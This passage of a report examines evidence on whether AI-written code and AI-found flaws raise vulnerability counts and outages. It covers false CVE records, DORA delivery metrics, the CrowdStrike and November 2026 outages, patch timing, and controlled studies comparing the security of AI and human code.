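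The false records had already entered the official databases, and the US National Vulnerability Database had rated several as critical. Berger explains that MITRE's public form does not verify submitters' identities, that the national database stopped analysing every record in depth in February 2024, and that no step requires proof that the flaw exists. SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE had never contacted the project. MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July. Coopersmith (2026) observes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that most organisations assigning CVE numbers for other people's code work on an honour system because they lack the money or means to reproduce each report.

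The 54 false records from one account are about 0.05% of the year's total, so they explain almost none of the surge. They are also a poor guide to how many other false records got through. The quality of reports also seems to have improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February because of invented reports. Later reports were mostly genuine and came in large numbers, though many were duplicates or described ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

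### How to correct the count

One correction is to date each flaw by the commit (the recorded code change) that introduced it. Suppose a project disclosed 100 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 200 in 2026, and its developers adopted AI tools and added 1 million lines of code in 2025 and 2 million in 2026.

| When the flaw entered the code | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 70 | 140 |
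| From 2022 to the year before disclosure | 20 | 30 |
| The year of disclosure | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The total doubled, but 70 of the 100 extra flaws date from 2021 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all code. Counting only flaws introduced and found within the same calendar year gives a fairer comparison, because both years' code had equally little time for its flaws to surface. The number of these flaws rose from 10 to 30, and their rate per million new lines rose 50%, from 10 to 15.

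Better detection could explain even that. If 2026 tools are twice as likely to catch a new flaw as 2025 tools were, the older tools would have found only 15 of the 30, or 7.5 per million lines. The new code would then have become safer per line.

Finding the commit that introduced a flaw requires the project's history, so outsiders can't do it for Microsoft's 1,415 advisories. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that estimates of when a single flaw was introduced can be wrong by years, which makes it harder to tell flaws introduced before 2022 from later ones. A flaw introduced in 2026 may still be a person's mistake, so linking a CVE record to AI-written code also requires evidence of what wrote the commit.

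Another correction is to count only exploited vulnerabilities, which removes most trivial and invented records. The count then depends on attackers' effort as well as code quality. VulnCheck's median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 80 days in early 2026, so counts for the latest months always look too low. Assessing new code also requires knowing when each exploited flaw was introduced, but the Google and VulnCheck figures use disclosure dates.

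The most direct way to remove differences in searching is to run the same tool on old and new code. Suppose a 2026 scanner finds 40 flaws in the million lines that the invented project added in 2025 and 64 in the 2 million lines it added in 2026. The rate falls by a fifth, from 40 to 32 per million lines, but the project still added 60% more flaws because it wrote twice as much code. The scanner has to examine each year's code as it stood when developers merged it, since later repairs would make the older code look better than it was. If the scanner is a language model, its training data may include the older flaws and their published fixes, which would make old code look worse than new. Traditional static analysis avoids that problem but misses some of the most serious flaws, such as the clinic's missing permission check.

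## Whether faster release alone causes more failures

Teams release software more often when they have more known flaws to fix and when AI tools help them finish features sooner. If speed alone makes software fail more often, some of the harm that people blame on AI-written code would also have come from human-written code released on the same schedule. The decade before 2021 provides a way to check, because many companies went from one or two releases a year to one every few weeks, or hundreds a day, while people still wrote nearly all the code.

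### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Before 2011, Mozilla often took a year or more to finish a major version of Firefox. After releasing Firefox 4 in March 2011, it switched to a new major version every six weeks. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) compared versions from before and after the switch in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* Under the six-week schedule, users did not meet significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser typically crashed sooner after users started it.

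This was a before-and-after comparison of one project, and Mozilla changed more than the schedule. Although the release cycle was six weeks, each change now spent about twelve weeks in two test versions, run by volunteers, before it reached ordinary users.

Mozilla also changed how it tested when it sped up releases. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2015), Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues examined 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual Firefox tests between 2006 and 2012. Testers had worked through the whole set under the old schedule, but under the new one they ran fewer tests and concentrated on the riskiest features. Mozilla found it harder to keep a large community of volunteer testers and hired more contractors, so part of the effect of faster release may have been higher spending on testing instead of more bugs.

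In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014) compared the security of Mozilla's six-week versions with that of its extended support release, which is meant for organisations that dislike frequent change. The extended release stays mostly frozen for about a year, apart from security and stability fixes. Both versions begin as the same code from the same programmers, which removes many of the differences that spoil comparisons between projects. The six-week versions did not have a higher rate of reported vulnerabilities. Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, so constant change gives new code some temporary protection.

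That protection may hide flaws as well as prevent attacks. Firefox flaws often stay hidden for years, so many that developers introduced in the first years of rapid release would still have been unknown when Clark and colleagues counted. Their result is good evidence that six-week releases did not produce an early jump in vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about the eventual total.

### Why fast teams often failed less

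Some companies released much more often than Mozilla. In continuous deployment, a change goes live soon after it passes its checks, so a company may release hundreds of times a day. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) found no loss of productivity or quality as Facebook's engineering team grew about twentyfold and its codebase about fiftyfold. Some of the researchers worked at the companies they studied. Facebook and OANDA, a currency-trading company, both ran their software on their own servers, where engineers can usually undo a bad change in minutes. Companies whose software runs on customers' machines have less control.

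The broadest evidence comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys software professionals every year. It measures speed by how often a team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users. Its main measures of stability are the change failure rate and the time a team needs to recover from a failed release. In its 2024 report, DORA sorted respondents' teams into four groups:

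| Group | Release frequency | Change failure rate | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day, on demand | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Between once a day and once a week | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Between once a week and once a month | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Between once a month and once every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

In DORA's figures, the slowest teams had the highest change failure rate and the fastest had the lowest. The usual explanation is that frequent releases are small, so reviewers can read each change properly and engineers have few places to look when something breaks. Frequent release also forces a team to automate its tests and its method of undoing changes. However, good tests and tidy code could instead be what allows a team to release often. The figures are also people's own estimates, and the "high" group had twice the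 failure rate of the "medium" group despite releasing more often.

The comparison between fast and slow teams also depends on whether it uses failures per release, failures per month, or hours spent recovering. A team that releases three times a day has about 60 releases in a month of 20 working days, and if 5% fail, it has three failures a month. A team that releases every two months and fails 40% of the time averages 0.2 failures a month, one-fifteenth as many. If the fast team recovers within an hour each time, it spends less than three hours a month recovering, while the slow team, which needs at least a week per failure, averages more than 30.

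These measures capture few security flaws like the clinic's open table, so a team could release such a flaw and still have an excellent change failure rate.

### What changed when teams adopted AI

DORA began to find a link with less stable delivery once it asked about AI. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the amount of change teams deliver. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 90% of whom used AI at work, AI adoption was linked to higher throughput but still to lower stability. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, sums up the result as teams shipping more and breaking more of what they ship.

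DORA suggested in 2024 that larger changes might explain the loss of stability. A programmer with an AI tool can produce more code in the same time, and may bundle it into larger releases. Larger releases fail more often even when the code is no worse. If every 100 lines of code, whether from a person or a model, carry a 1% chance of breaking something, a 200-line release fails about 2% of the time and a 1,000-line release about 10% of the time. A team that moved from the smaller size to the larger after adopting AI would see its change failure rate rise about fivefold with no change in quality per line.

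The DORA surveys can't separate the effect of large batches from that of worse code, because they collect data on teams, not individual changes. They also don't show whether teams that adopted AI heavily differed in other ways, such as having newer products or more pressure to deliver. If large batches are the problem, a team can fix it by splitting its work into smaller changes, whether people or AI wrote the code.

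### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The most damaging rapid release on record shows a different danger, which is how many machines a single release can reach. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company tested new versions of Falcon at length, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files, called Rapid Response Content, that described new kinds of attack to look for. These went to every customer at once so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly.

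According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, the trouble began that February, when a new version of Falcon added a way to detect misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 input values, but the code that fed the detector supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it. CrowdStrike released those rules in March and April without trouble.

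On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's automatic validator should have blocked the file, but it was written on the wrong assumption that 21 values would be supplied. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had been affected by then. Many crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

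CrowdStrike does not attribute the failure to AI-written code. The mismatch was already five months old, so the fast release did not create it, but it left no chance to stop the rollout. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later introduced staged releases for these files, let customers control when they arrive, and made Falcon check the number of inputs.

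In a change failure rate, the July file would count as one bad release among many good ones. The rate doesn't reflect how many people a failure affects, so it is of limited use to anyone worried about rare disasters.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

In November 2026 several large systems failed within a week, and many people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports the organisations' explanations. None of them reported evidence of a cyberattack, and the US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked. The incidents were outages rather than breaches, but they are relevant here because fixes for flaws found by AI may have caused some of them.

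In its incident report, published on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blames the outage on a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect existed only in Exchange Online's configuration, not in standard Windows. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces it to an update that Microsoft shipped in July. The update caused lock contention, in which many parts of a program wait for exclusive access to the same resource, and the waiting used up the servers' processing capacity and memory.

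The effect is worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. It had followed ordinary good practice by testing the update in the laboratory and then on small parts of its network, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

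On the evening of 11 November, New York time, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, onto the same gateways, which already had nearly 14% of their capacity out of service. When American offices reached their busiest hours the next day, servers stopped responding, and the automatic system sent their users to healthy servers, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft says it could normally have handled the extra traffic, reduced capacity and American peak together, but that the defect made the combination dangerous.

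Engineers began deploying a fix about 15 hours after they recognised the problem. Constantin reports that their usual tools, which undo recent changes, could not quickly reverse one made months earlier. DORA's fastest teams have the advantage of quick recovery, but that depends on faults becoming apparent soon after release.

A slower release schedule might not have helped. The defect had gone undetected through three months of real use, and only a test on newer hardware with realistic traffic was likely to expose it. Microsoft said that "AI / agents" did not cause the outage. Woodruff takes that to rule out AI-written code, but Microsoft may have meant only agents acting on the live system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues add that Microsoft did not immediately explain what the July fix was for, so a connection with the security rush is possible, but there is no evidence for one.

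On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held departures across the United States for more than four hours after its contractor L3Harris installed a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install it on 21 October, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). On the second attempt they forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre-optic line was making the router hard to configure. Messages then flooded the network over a backup copper line and made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

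L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Transport secretary Sean Duffy also faulted the contractor's monitoring and said the FAA must improve its own, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. No one in these accounts describes a security patch. Silverman (2026), in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*, reports Duffy's explanation that the telecoms provider had forced the move from copper to fibre. Staff did the work during the day because they considered remote sites low-risk.

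Haste seems to have mattered in a more ordinary way, since technicians continued an installation that was visibly going wrong. A similar router in Amarillo, Texas, had also had problems after an installation a few weeks earlier. L3Harris says it has done thousands of these upgrades without disrupting air traffic control. That suggests a low change failure rate, but it did not protect the FAA from one change that could affect most of the network.

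JPMorgan Chase said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems and delayed customers' transactions, but did not say in that statement whether a security patch had introduced the bug. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the "banking outages" and to the failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

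The most direct claim comes from a *Washington Sun* report, which *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises. Three unnamed people familiar with private talks told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes, made for flaws that AI models had found, for temporarily overwhelming their systems. If the report is accurate, the people who run the systems accept the link between rushed fixes and outages, but the banks have not published a technical account that outsiders could check.

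An internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went down on 17 November. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". In October, AI had helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is compatible with the agency's, because patching is a common form of maintenance. Clayton's statement is the strongest public evidence that a rush to fix AI-found flaws caused any of these outages.

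| Organisation | What its own account blames | Link to rushed patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A dormant defect in a July update, exposed by high load | None shown |
| FAA | A router installation on a faulty line | None; the work was a telecoms upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware | Warner's office and unnamed sources assert it |
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | Clayton says so on the record |

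Clayton applied the explanation more widely, saying that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). The accounts from Microsoft and the FAA give that theory little support. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, doubt that AI tools are the main cause. They blame technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make old systems fragile, and the loss of staff who understood those systems. They also think outsiders are unlikely ever to learn whether AI-written code contributed, because companies want to protect their investments in AI. Their explanation fits the FAA's ageing network well, but they give no measurements of technical debt at the organisations involved, so for the banks it remains as unproven as the patching theory.

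One week is also a poor sample. Woodruff cites a tracker of major outages at four cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare) that lists 63 since 2020, 19 of them in 2026 by mid-November. That is more than twice the average of about seven a year over the previous six years. Part of the difference may come from patchier records for 2020 than for 2026, and the companies' services have also grown. Most of the outages began when somebody made a change, so growth in the number of changes would help explain a rise.

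### Slow patches leave holes, fast patches break things

Slow patching caused harm at Equifax, and CrowdStrike caused harm by sending a protective update everywhere at once. Organisations have always had to choose between these risks, and the surge in discovered flaws has made the choice harder. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

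Volume alone can cause more outages. Suppose one fix in 1,000 breaks something important, and an organisation installs every fix. With 170 fixes a month, the chance of at least one breakage is

1 − 0.999^170 ≈ 16%,

and with 1,400 it is about 75%. The failure rate per fix has not moved. In practice no organisation uses every product that Microsoft patches, and one monthly update bundles many fixes together, so the true chances are different, but they would rise in the same direction. If staff also test each fix less carefully, the failure rate per fix goes up as well.

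Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, Forlini reports, citing CNBC. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told her that teams do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can use known flaws. He considers the disruption necessary and, like Talos's researchers, expects it to pass. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, attributes the disruption to poor implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems that the patch affects. Each explanation may apply to different organisations.

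Whether to wait depends on the flaw. Taking an extra week to test a fix is worthwhile when

(chance of an outage if rushed − chance if tested) × cost of an outage

is greater than

chance of a break-in during that week × cost of a break-in.

Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes an outage from 1% to 0.2%, an outage costs $5 million, and a break-in costs $50 million. Testing saves $40,000 on average, so waiting is the better choice only if the chance of a break-in that week is below 0.08%. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that attackers used about 0.6% of newly published flaws within 31 days, and any one organisation faces only a fraction of those attacks. A week of testing would therefore be worthwhile for most flaws. If attackers are already using a flaw and the affected system is open to the internet, the weekly risk could easily be far above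 0.08%, and the organisation should patch at once and accept the risk of an outage.

The calculation is less favourable to waiting if attackers usually strike as quickly as they did with the BeyondTrust flaw. It also assumes that someone is free to test the fixes. An organisation facing hundreds of fixes may have to choose which ones to test, and delaying a fix for a week doesn't make it safer if nobody tests it in that time.

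## Controlled tests of AI-written code against human-written code

Records of releases and outages seldom show whether a person or a model wrote the code that failed. Researchers running an experiment know who or what wrote the code, so they can test directly whether AI-written code contains more vulnerabilities than code people write for the same purpose. Most published experiments can't answer that question because they test only models and don't measure how often programmers leave flaws in their code on the same tasks.

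### What a fair comparison requires

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) sets out conditions for comparing human-written code with AI-written code. The people and the model should get the same task and instructions, and their programs should run in the same environment. The code must work before anyone scores its security, because a program that does nothing has no security flaws. Several people should write the human code, since one programmer may be unusually careful or careless. The model should attempt each task more than once, since its answer varies from run to run.

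Earlier comparisons broke these rules in different ways. Egli and Balebako describe one in which Cotroneo and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. Cotroneo and colleagues prompted the models with descriptions and function headers from the finished human code, so the models had a different starting point from the people. Licorish and colleagues compared human and model code on the same 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human code. Egli and Balebako found that such studies disagree on whether people or models write safer code.

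The choice of tasks can also decide the result. Asare and colleagues built prompts from vulnerabilities that people had already introduced into real programs, so people had failed every task in the set. Copilot repeated the same mistake in about 33% of cases. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, take this as a sign that Copilot does no worse than developers, but any tool that sometimes succeeded would beat people on these tasks. A fair set would include tasks that people had got right.

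Counting only working code is sensible, but it can introduce its own bias. If an AI tool helps weaker programmers finish a task, the working programs in the AI group come from weaker programmers, on average, than those in the other group.

### Scores for models alone

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on 89 scenarios built around MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it generated were vulnerable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), which summarizes the study. The researchers chose situations in which a dangerous mistake was easy to make, so the figure does not measure how often Copilot's everyday output was vulnerable. Copilot was also in its first year at the time.

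Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a similar test of current models. Veracode sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. Both a safe and an unsafe version would satisfy the comment, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool.

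A pass means this tool found no known flaw in one short function. Veracode also checks that the code compiles, which is a much weaker test than checking that it works correctly. The four flaw types do not include missing authorisation, the flaw in the clinic's database.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, gives an average pass rate of 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score, at 68%. The average hides large differences between types of flaw, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) lists:

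| Type of flaw | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser | 15% |
| Log injection, in which an attacker's input forges entries in a program's log | 12% |

The headline figure depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose to test. Without log injection, the average of the other three would be 62%, and with only cryptography and SQL injection it would be 85%. The headline figure also doesn't match the average of the four rates, which is 49%, even though each type has the same number of tasks. The July release gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general ones, but does not explain why the overall figure is higher than both.

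*BaxBench* (2025) is a stricter test, with 392 tasks that each ask a model to write the server side of a web application. It checks that the application works, then attacks it with real exploits and counts a security failure when an attack succeeds. Across 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, roughly half of the working programs were exploitable. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, ran the benchmark's 28 scenarios on Claude Opus 4.5, and 9 of the 26 working programs (35%) were exploitable. The lower rate may reflect progress, but Farinha's run covered only one programming framework, with one attempt per scenario.

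Scores for the same model can differ widely between tests. GPT-5.5 passes 68% of Veracode's tasks. On the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, another security vendor, Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the highest security score of 21 agent and model combinations, at 24%, and a functional score of 84.9%. Andročec cites a third test, SusVibes, in which agents add features to existing open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions on that test were secure. Working in a large project that other people wrote may be harder than filling in one function.

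*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested 3,500 programs from seven models with an analysis tool made by Cobalt AI, the company Blain and Noiseux founded. The tool flagged 55.8% as vulnerable. For 1,055 of the flagged programs, a little over half, a solver also proved the fault mathematically by producing a specific input that triggers it. A common case is C code that reserves memory for *n* items without checking whether *n* times the item size is too large for the computer to represent. If it is, the total wraps round to a small number, and the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved.

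The proof shows that such an *n* exists, but not that an attacker could supply it, because other code in a real program might keep *n* small. Blain and Noiseux observe that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks this check, and suggest that models learned the habit from that code. If so, human programmers might well have failed many of the same tasks, but the study did not test them.

Some study designs cannot support even a ranking of models. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had three chatbots write three scripts each, then asked an AI reviewer to list up to five vulnerabilities in each script. The reviewer listed exactly five for every script, so the total of 45 reflects the limit in the prompt. The close agreement between the three chatbots may also be partly due to that limit.

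Trent's *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (2026) repeats a claim that AI-written code has about 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human-written code, and attributes it to "secondary analyses citing Veracode data". Veracode's benchmark contains no human-written code, so it cannot be the source of that ratio.

### What changes when the prompt mentions security

Farinha distinguishes two reasons a model might fail a security test. It may be unable to write the secure version, or it may be able to but not infer that the task requires it. Asking for security in the prompt should reduce only the second kind of failure.

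To measure the effect of such a request, Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications, from a page that greets the user by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, built each one twice. The two prompts were identical except that one ended with a paragraph requiring specific security protections, such as parameterised database queries, strongly hashed passwords, and rules that let users act only on their own data. A fixed set of scanners then examined all 400 applications.

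Adding the paragraph to the prompt cut findings per application by about a third, from roughly 20 to 13 or 14, and worked about equally well with both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about outside components rose from 198 to 344, so the total number of serious findings went up. The agents had met the new requirements by installing more packages, about six per application on average instead of three. When the specification had no users or accounts, 95% of the comparable Node.js applications still included a login or session package with the paragraph in the prompt, against 45% without it.

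Three packages accounted for all the extra component warnings that Andročec could trace to newly added packages. One was `bcrypt`, a password-hashing library that compiles part of itself during installation and pulls in older components to do so. None of the twelve applications that used only alternatives without this step had a serious component warning. The agents chose the libraries themselves, so the comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that specifying which library to use in the prompt would avoid much of the problem.

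These are scanner findings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them. More than half came from a passive scan of the running application, which detects problems such as missing security headers and loose cookie settings. The scanners could also miss flaws such as the clinic's lack of access rules.

Farinha tested a more selective method, in which software looks up the security requirements that seem to fit a task and gives them to the model. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. On BaxBench, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But 21 of 28 programs worked, down from 26, so the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

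Some of the lost programs failed because they were stricter than the tests expected. One refused to start because the benchmark's secret key was only 11 characters long. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register with "pass1". A person who took the requirements seriously might have failed those tests too. The size of the gain is uncertain because Farinha wrote the manual that the requirements came from, and the study used one attempt per task.

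Blain and Noiseux found a much smaller effect. Telling five models to apply security best practices cut the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, and one model did slightly worse. They tested older models than Andročec did, and different flaws. Andročec's paragraph of instructions named the protections to use, and it mostly improved settings that an agent chooses once for a whole application. Blain and Noiseux saw modest gains in password handling and cryptography but almost none in memory allocation. An instruction therefore seems to help most when the model already knows a safe option and only has to choose it.

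Developers may not give such instructions. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them do coding tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The sample was small, and no group worked without AI. Still, the result suggests benchmarks that leave security out of their prompts, such as Veracode's, resemble how at least some professionals use these tools.

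### Programmers with and without an assistant

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early trials with human participants, which gave different results. Perry and colleagues had 47 students and professionals do security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list in C, and those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Blain and Noiseux overstate Sandoval's result when they cite it as evidence that AI users introduced more vulnerabilities.

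The Perry and Sandoval trials both used versions of Codex, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Each gave the same work to people with and without AI and had dozens of participants, so they meet the basic conditions better than any benchmark of models alone. Their most obvious difference is that Perry chose several tasks in which security was the main difficulty, whereas Sandoval set one ordinary programming exercise. In a later trial, Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C. Those with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one, and the sample was too small to show why.

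Jost and colleagues ran a larger trial with 159 freelance developers, 53 in each of three groups. One group worked without AI, one with the free version of Gemini, and one with the paid version. Participants did not know the study was comparing AI tools. They all built the same small web application, in which users register, log in, and keep a list of links, and were asked to pay attention to security. Two researchers examined each program by hand for five flaws and gave it a point for each one it avoided. They scored only the 138 programs that worked.

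The mean scores were 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The main result is the pairwise comparisons of these groups, corrected by Tukey's method because making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one difference will look real by chance.

| Comparison | Odds of avoiding a flaw, first group relative to second | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
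| No AI and free Gemini | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| No AI and paid Gemini | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Free and paid Gemini | 0.85 | 0.68 |

None of the differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's regression table shows a significant advantage for paid Gemini over no AI (*p* = 0.025), but that *p*-value isn't adjusted for the other two comparisons. The text gives the same estimated advantage, with an adjusted *p*-value that is not significant. The adjusted figure is safer because the trial set out to compare all three groups. The text and table also give different results for the benefit of programming experience, though it is significant in both.

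The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.17 points without AI and 1.10 with paid Gemini. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting the 0.45-point gap between those two groups would take about 100 working programs in each, and more with Tukey's correction. The trial had 47 without AI and 50 with paid Gemini. The results do make a large harm from Gemini unlikely on this task, because both AI groups scored higher than the group without AI.

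The gains came mostly from two flaws:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Insecure password storage fell from 40% to about 19% across the two AI groups. Vulnerability to cross-site request forgery barely changed. In this attack, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. Only four participants in the trial reported doing anything to prevent it. Gemini helped with familiar protections, but few people asked about the less familiar ones and Gemini rarely supplied them.

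This table also shows why a model's failure rate means little without a human baseline. Models fail 85% of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks, and 79% of the freelancers who worked without AI left the same type of flaw in their programs. The tasks and judges differ, so the two figures don't show that people and models are equally bad, but they do show that high failure rates aren't limited to models.

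The trial meets most of Egli and Balebako's conditions. All participants had the same task and instructions, and many people wrote the code. But fewer people produced a working program with free Gemini (41) than with paid Gemini (50 of 53) or without AI (47). If the 12 who failed with free Gemini were weaker programmers, dropping them raised that group's average. The researchers also could not watch participants work. They excluded seven people in the group without AI for using it anyway, and others may have used it without admitting it.

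Mousavi and colleagues recorded the screens of 44 professional developers working on machines that the researchers controlled. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI, in varying order. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop application read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, the standard system for granting an application limited access without giving it a password.

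None of the 44 developers wrote a fully secure solution to either task. In the connection task, no program checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was trying to reach, so an attacker intercepting the connection could have impersonated the server. In that task, 19 of the 22 developers working without Copilot and 18 of the 22 working with it used an outdated encryption standard or left the choice to the system. In the Gmail task, every program the researchers could analyse lacked two standard protections against forged or intercepted authorisations.

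Each person worked both with and without Copilot, but on different tasks, so the comparison for each task is between two separate groups of 22 people. This makes the design less powerful than it sounds. The trial also can't show whether Copilot makes a mistake more likely when everybody makes that mistake. It can rule out only that Copilot of that generation was good enough to prevent these mistakes without specific prompting.

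Copilot helped people finish the Gmail task. With it, 20 of 22 people wrote a working program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes. The programs had about the same number of flaws each, but the Copilot group produced twice as many working programs, all of them insecure.

### Developers who think their code is secure

In Perry's trial, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Such confidence may lead developers to release code without having it checked. Later trials found overconfidence both with and without AI.

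After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Every solution was insecure, but only 8 of 44 people disagreed after working without Copilot, and 3 of 44 after working with it. This difference was in the same direction as Perry's result but was not statistically significant. In the Gemini trial, all three groups gave their own code nearly the same average security rating, between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, although their programs avoided only about two of the five flaws. AI may increase overconfidence, but programmers in both studies were overconfident even without it.

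Knowing about security did not reliably help. In the Gemini trial, freelancers with security experience scored slightly lower than those without it, 1.95 against 2.20. Jost and colleagues suggest that the experienced freelancers may have been overconfident, but the difference was not significant and relied on self-reported experience.

In Mousavi's trial, only two of the 44 participants deliberately brought up security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the participants' chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 programs, but it added the missing certificate check in only 42% of cases and never mentioned the two missing protections in the Gmail task. A developer who made the same request would have received a better program but might well have wrongly believed it was now safe.

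### The newest models have no human comparison

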